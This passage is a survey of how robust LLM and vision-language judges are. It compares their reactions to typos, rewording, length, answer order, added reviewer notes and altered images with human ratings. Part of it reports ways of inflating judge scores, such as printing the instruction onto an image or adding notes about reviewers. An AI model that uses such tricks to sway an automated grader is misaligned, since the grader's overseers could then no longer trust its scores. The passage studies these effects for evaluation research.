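The equivalent for rubrics is to grade each item under several wordings and take the majority verdict. Weng and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It should protect against one unlucky phrasing, and an item whose verdict depends on the wording is a good candidate for human review. It won't correct a misreading that all the wordings produce. A developer who already runs a judge several times to reduce jitter could use a different wording in each run without making more calls. Three wordings in two orders would take six calls per pair. Most of the extra work is checking that the wordings are equivalent, which takes more annotation as the policy gets longer.

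Combining different judges may also help, because in the policy study they mostly flipped on different records. Weng and colleagues prove that if three judges flip independently, their majority verdict flips on a clear record with probability at most 3u², where u is the average flip probability of one judge. If u is 8%, the limit is just under 2%.

However, the proof assumes that at least two judges must flip to change the majority, which is true only if all three initially agreed. When they start with two votes for "unsafe" and one for "safe", a single flip can be enough, and the majority changes about 14% of the time. Based on the agreement rates between GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and DeepSeek, all three gave the same verdict on about 80% of records, so the combined flip rate would be around 4%. That is half the rate of a single judge, but it requires three times as many calls and is a much smaller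 improvement than the proof implies.

#### Publishing the settings

Developers can also keep irrelevant text out of the rubric, and version numbers are easy to remove. When the researchers added version numbers and review notes to the policy, the four smaller judges flipped 43 verdicts in total, 35 of them from "safe" to "unsafe". Some of these flips are jitter.

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a Judge Card listing the exact model version, date, policy, temperature, rules for reading verdicts, number of reruns, and jitter and flip rates. Publishing the settings lets others tell whether two sets of verdicts are comparable, though it doesn't make a judge more stable.

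The results changed when the researchers later repeated their tests with the same policy and the same named models, which the providers may have updated in the meantime. Gemini's excess flip rate fell from 7.6% to 3.2%, Haiku's jitter rose from 0.7% to 2.3%, and DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48.

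## Which human invariances carry over to language-based graders

People sometimes prefer an answer because it is longer or because they read it last, so an LLM judge that reacts to length or order may only be reacting as people do. Whether that counts as a fault depends on how much people react to the same change.

A human invariance could carry over to a grader in several senses. The grader might ignore the changes that people ignore. It might also start to react at the same size of change as people do, which the comparison of rotation thresholds tested for image metrics. Or it might only rank changes by importance as people do, for example by penalising a false statement more than a typo.

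For text, researchers have mostly tested whether graders ignore harmless changes, usually without collecting new human ratings. A few have compared how people and models rank changes, but on questions other than quality. Experiments that measure both a human threshold and a judge's threshold on the same altered texts are hard to find.

### Identical appearance and typos

Human invariance to look-alike letters needs the least evidence from human readers, because they can't tell these letters from the originals. Language-based graders don't share this invariance, since look-alike letters brought the reward models in reWordBench close to chance. There is much less evidence on how current LLM judges handle them in ordinary prose.

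Typos are different because people do react to them. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) asked 217 people to compare pairs of tweets that differed only in the spelling of one word. They rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, both from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. Twelve language models then rated the same pairs. The table shows how far the ratings fell with the non-standard spelling.

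| Spelling | Formality, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 |
| Wrong key ("shpuld") | 36 | 31 | 57 | 73 |
| Dropped g ("workin") | 47 | 42 | 41 | 53 |
| Missing vowels ("wknd") | 49 | 36 | 43 | 60 |
| Number for letters ("l8") | 56 | 49 | 34 | 62 |

Accidental typos lowered both people's and GPT-5's ratings of a writer's carefulness more than their ratings of formality. Across all seven kinds of spelling, GPT-5's carefulness ratings fell by 62 points on average, compared with 42 for people, while its formality ratings fell slightly less than people's did. When the seven kinds are ranked by the size of the drop, people's and GPT-5's rankings correlate at 0.71 for formality and 0.64 for carefulness. With only seven kinds, neither correlation is statistically significant.

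The study also shows how a high correlation with human ratings can mislead. GPT-5's ratings of individual tweets correlated with people's at 0.85, but its drops correlated with theirs at only 0.52. The best model for drops, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 0.58. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that a model that rated every standard spelling about 100 and every other spelling about 0 would have a correlation of 0.72 for ratings and roughly zero for drops. People don't agree closely on the drops either. The correlation between one participant's drops and the average of the others' was 0.39 for formality and 0.42 for carefulness.

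These results may overstate how much typos matter to ordinary readers, because the participants knew the study was about spelling and saw the relevant words underlined. A writer who seems careless may also still give a good answer.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tests a task closer to grading. It added spelling errors to written responses and found that an LLM-based scoring system hardly changed its marks until about 30% of characters were wrong. If errors fell independently on each character, about five in six five-letter words would then contain one. The paper calls the system robust, but it compares the marks only with the system's own marks for the clean responses. A teacher might well have become stricter long before that point. One of the four bias judges that Ryu and colleagues tested changed over 10% of its verdicts when the text was much less damaged, so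 tolerance of typos seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task.

### Rewording, layout and length

Several of the best human comparisons come from *Inside the Unfair Judge*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026). They altered answers to 4,500 benchmark questions in seven ways and had LLM judges score each version from 1 to 10. Graduate students then compared altered answers with the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equivalent and 1 meant much worse. Three students rated each pair, and there were 250 pairs for each kind of change they rated.

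One change made the tone of a plain answer about a man lying on moss in a forest either more scholarly or more emotional, with phrases such as "wretched, damp moss". People rated overall quality 2.97 on average, which an equivalence test placed within the preset margin of 0.30 around 3. The score from Llama-3.1-8B, a small judge, rose by 0.17 points for scholarly rewrites and fell by 0.07 for emotional ones. This is one of the few cases where a visible change had little effect on both human ratings and a judge's scores.

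Other kinds of rewording do affect people's preferences. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions a language model had reworded to improve them. They tended to prefer the reworded versions, especially for clarity and excitement, although they preferred some originals and often had no clear preference. A judge that scores a paraphrase higher may therefore match human preferences, which is another reason not to treat every paraphrase failure in reWordBench as a fault.

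#### Layout and citations

Human ratings of the same text in different layouts are harder to find. Some readers in the science study named formatting and bullet lists as signs that a language model had helped with a text, and they mostly spoke negatively about such writing. Yet readers tended to prefer the reworded texts, so people's stated dislikes can't replace their ratings. For graders, the Judge Reliability Harness found a layout effect on one of its three benchmarks, but it had no human ratings of the altered layouts for comparison.

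Citations show a difference in the other direction. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that citation count and citation mismatch had strongly negative effects on human preferences but not on those of its automatic judges. Under three kinds of citation damage, however, the judges preferred the altered answer 6 to 20 percentage points less often than the intact one. The paper doesn't conclude that the judges check whether citations are valid, and a changed title or year could affect a judge's preference even if the judge can't identify the correct version.

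#### Length

Xu and colleagues also made answers slightly longer or shorter without changing their content. People gave these versions an average of 2.94 for overall quality, again within the margin of equivalence. Llama-3.1-8B added 0.16 points for longer versions and subtracted 0.60 for shorter ones. It therefore penalised cuts that people apparently found harmless when they saw both versions side by side.

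Results are less clear for comparisons between different answers. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, by Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), people chose the longer answer 52% of the time, GPT-4 56% and ChatGPT 63%. With 750 pairs, the human figure can't be distinguished from an even split. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 53.7% of comparisons by LLM judges. The citation study found larger effects, with longer answers gaining 5.9% to 11.2% in win rate from three LLM judges but no advantage from a trained reward model.

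A longer answer may also contain more useful information, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a preference for length. The experiment with lightly edited answers better separates the effect of length from that of information, although it covers only small changes.

### Order of answers

Human raters may have a slight position bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences, reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions and suggests that the answer read last may leave a stronger impression. Koo and colleagues showed people each pair in both orders and counted how often they picked the first answer both times and how often they picked the last both times. The higher figure was about 20%, below the roughly 25% that random choice would give for each. Without the lower figure, it is unclear whether people favoured one position.

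LLM judges vary much more with presentation order. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had a judge compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edits won 55.6% of comparisons when they came first and 20.2% when they came second. Repeated runs in the same order gave highly consistent results, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), the bias went the other way. Judges agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second.

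The position bonus from the Bradley–Terry formula allows a rough comparison. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of comparisons that an item wins in the first and second positions, the bonus for coming first is

b = ½[ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))].

This gives a bonus of 0.80 for the video judge and −0.14 for the judges in *Direct Advantage Regression*, where the minus sign means that coming second helped. If the human difference of 5.1% is the gap between two shares that add up to 100%, the human bonus is about −0.10. The video judge's bonus is larger than the quality gap between the human and AI edits, which is 0.57 by the same formula, so the winner changed with the order.

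These estimates ignore ties and come from different tasks, so they don't show how many times more biased any judge is than people. But a large position bias isn't inevitable. In the sortition study, judges ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of coming top ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. With no position bias, it would be 20% in every position.

### Notes about the author or other reviewers

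Some edits add a claim about the answer without changing the answer itself. Xu and colleagues added notes about how previous reviewers had rated the answer, who had written it, or whether anyone had revised it. They also inserted citations or "citation needed" marks. The table compares the human ratings with the effect of the unfavourable versions on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Addition | Human rating of overall quality (3 = equivalent) | Change in the judge's score |
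|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 2.97 | −1.56 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group | 2.98 | −0.94 |
| Claims lack citations | 2.96 | −0.79 |
| Nobody has reviewed this AI output | 2.99 | −0.57 |

The judge's average score on unaltered answers was 5.84, so the note about reviewers lowered it by about a third of the largest possible drop. People's ratings fell by less than 2% of the largest possible drop. Larger judges weren't always less affected. Averaged over the unfavourable changes, scores fell by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.85 for Llama, but by 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, which is larger than Llama.

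However, people saw two copies of the same answer side by side, which made it obvious that only the note had changed, while the judge scored one answer at a time. The published prompt templates also have a place for the answer but none for the question, so the judge may have had little other information on which to base its score.

The average human ratings also don't separate favourable notes from unfavourable ones. If the pairs included both, some people could have raised their ratings for one kind and lowered them for the other. This is less of a concern for the changes in length and tone, because people judged the altered answer worse in only 5% to 6% of those individual ratings.

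Koo and colleagues found that people respond to a false claim about majority opinion when they compare different answers. They told human and model raters that most people believed one answer was better. The researchers expected an unbiased rater to choose that answer 25% of the time, but people chose it 47% of the time and Vicuna, a small model from 2023, chose it 81% of the time. GPT-4 never chose it, so it wasn't invariant either, because an unaffected judge should sometimes agree with the claim by coincidence.

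The two studies are compatible if people use such claims mainly when they are unsure which answer is better, since there is nothing to be unsure about when the answers are identical. A fair comparison would therefore show people and judges the note under the same conditions.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the judges. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they found directions in which these numbers shifted when a note lowered the score. Adding such a shift to the representation of a clean answer lowered the answer's score, and subtracting it from the representation of an altered answer mostly restored the score. A random shift of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the judge was responding to the note specifically and wasn't just confused by extra text.

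### Judges that see the picture

Vision-language judges are a more direct test of whether visual invariances carry over, because these language models receive the image itself. Many divide it into patches, so they could have the aliasing problem described earlier for vision transformers.

*Fooling the LVLM Judges*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), had eight of these judges score how well 500 generated pictures matched the instructions used to make them. The researchers then brightened the pictures, added black borders, printed their instructions on them or drew boxes around objects. The table gives the average score change in points for five of the judges.

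| Judge | Brighter | Black border | Printed instruction | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.82 | +0.10 |

Printing the instruction raised the average score of every judge in the table, and LLaVA's more than doubled on animals and indoor scenes. Brightness and borders had small effects, some of which may be random variation. Hwang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the average score for a type of picture rises at all. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini failed on 22 of 34 combinations of picture type and change, but 17 would be expected from random variation alone. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes barely altered how brightness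 or borders affected its scores.

People scored only the original pictures in this benchmark. We can reasonably assume that a black border wouldn't affect whether people think a picture shows three flamingos. That assumption is less safe for boxes, which could help people count objects, and for brightness changes, which could reveal something hidden in shadow.

One experiment did give people and models the same altered input. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), 50 people and several vision-language models rated words for qualities such as how easily they bring an image to mind. Each word came with either a blank white picture or a photograph. The photographs raised people's ratings, but many of the models' shifts were significantly larger, even when the photograph was unrelated or misleading. A test that required ratings to stay the same would count the models' entire shift as error,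 even though people's ratings also shifted to some extent.

#### Compression and shifts

Evidence on compression comes mostly from models that answer questions about images, not from judges. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested several JPEG quality levels and found that the choice of level could change the ranking of models with similar scores. It cites earlier research for the claim that changes above quality 70 are largely imperceptible. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tested three systems on deciding whether a picture was private, and found that LLaVA was the steadiest under compression, noise and changes in brightness.

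Direct tests of vision-language judges with one-pixel shifts or resizing are hard to find. They would be useful because developers already use these judges to compare compressed images. *VLIC* (2025) asks a judge which of two compressed versions is closer to the original, then repeats the question with the versions swapped and adds the ratings. Swapping addresses position bias, but it would not remove any sensitivity to slight misalignment, which would affect the ratings in both orders.

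#### Which changes matter most

*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models rank visual changes as people do. People and five vision-language models rated the same altered images of unfamiliar objects, though the question was about naming, not quality. The models' rank correlations with people ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across all 56 cases, but agreement was less even within each kind of change. GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall correlation, yet its correlation was 0.97 for colour changes and only 0.25 for background changes. Each kind had only eight cases, so these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a model can tell large changes from small ones overall and still misjudge particular kinds.

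### A threshold for text needs its own scale

Researchers can rotate a photograph by 1, 2 or 3 degrees and test both people and metrics at each angle. Some text changes also have a natural scale, such as the share of characters with typos or the percentage of extra words, but paraphrase doesn't. If we counted altered words, swapping in a synonym would count as much as deleting a "not", and embedding similarity has the weaknesses described earlier.

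Readers also notice most edits to text, so the relevant threshold is usually the point at which a change affects their opinion of the answer, rather than the point at which they detect it. That threshold might not exist for some changes, since readers may prefer a paraphrase however much it changes the wording, or stop caring about extra line breaks.

Human preferences can supply the missing scale. If 60% of people prefer the original to an altered version, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the two 0.41 units apart, and if 75% prefer it, 1.10 units apart. This works equally well for a paraphrase, a typo or a new layout, so nobody has to decide how many typos equal one reworded sentence. The difference scaling used in RAID could extend the scale to larger changes if readers judged which of two pairs differs more in quality.

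### A matched experiment

A matched experiment would give people and LLM judges the same original and altered answers, with the same instructions and in the same format. Nguyen and Rosseel show that the format matters. When models rated each tweet separately instead of in pairs, no model's drops in rating correlated with people's above 0.17.

The experiment would apply each change at several strengths where possible, such as typos in 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of words. It would also need identical pairs, to measure how often people and judges report a difference that isn't there, and pairs in which one answer contains a real error. Both groups would see every pair in both orders, though no person should see the same pair twice. The researchers could then compare the strength at which people prefer the original, say, 60% of the time with the strength at which the judge does.

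The real errors would provide a common reference for comparing people with judges that are more decisive. Suppose people prefer a clean answer to one with typos 60% of the time, and a true answer to a false one 90% of the time. Measured in log-odds, the typos then matter 0.41/2.20, or 18%, as much as the error. If a judge also prefers the true answer 90% of the time but prefers the clean one 80% of the time, its typo weight is 63% of its error weight, more than three times the figure for people.

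Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If people are evenly split, about 860 independent choices give an 80% chance of showing that their preference is within five points of 50%. Testing six changes at five strengths would take about 26,000 choices, which is between the sizes of the two RAID releases.

The table sets out the evidence available without such an experiment.

| Change | Human response | Grader response | Strength of evidence |
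|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | None possible if the font draws them identically | Several reward models fall close to guessing | Strong for these reward models; gap for current LLM judges in prose |
| Typos | Writers seem less careful | GPT-5 lowers carefulness more than people do; verdict changes vary widely between judges | Moderate for impressions of the writer; gap for answer quality |
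| Rewording | Changes of tone rated equivalent; texts reworded for clarity often preferred | One small judge hardly reacts to tone; reward models react to paraphrases | Moderate for tone; weak for paraphrase |
| Layout | Gap | Clearest effect on one of three benchmarks | Weak |
| Length | Small changes rated equivalent | Llama-3.1-8B penalises shortening; preference for longer answers varies | Moderate for small changes |
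| Order of answers | Slight bias in one dataset | From slight to very large bias | Moderate; gap for matched tests of current judges |
| Notes about reviewers | Little effect on identical answers; false majority claims affect choices between different answers | Large drop for a small judge | Moderate, but people and judges had different tasks |
| Brightness and borders | Gap | Small average rises in score | Weak |
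| Instruction printed on the picture | Gap | Higher average scores from all five judges in the table | Moderate for judges |
| Light JPEG compression | Largely imperceptible, according to earlier research | Can reorder models that answer questions; gap for judges | Weak |
| One-pixel shift | Hard to see; no reversals in a small preference test | Gap | Gap |
| Resizing | Gap for matched quality ratings | Gap | Gap |
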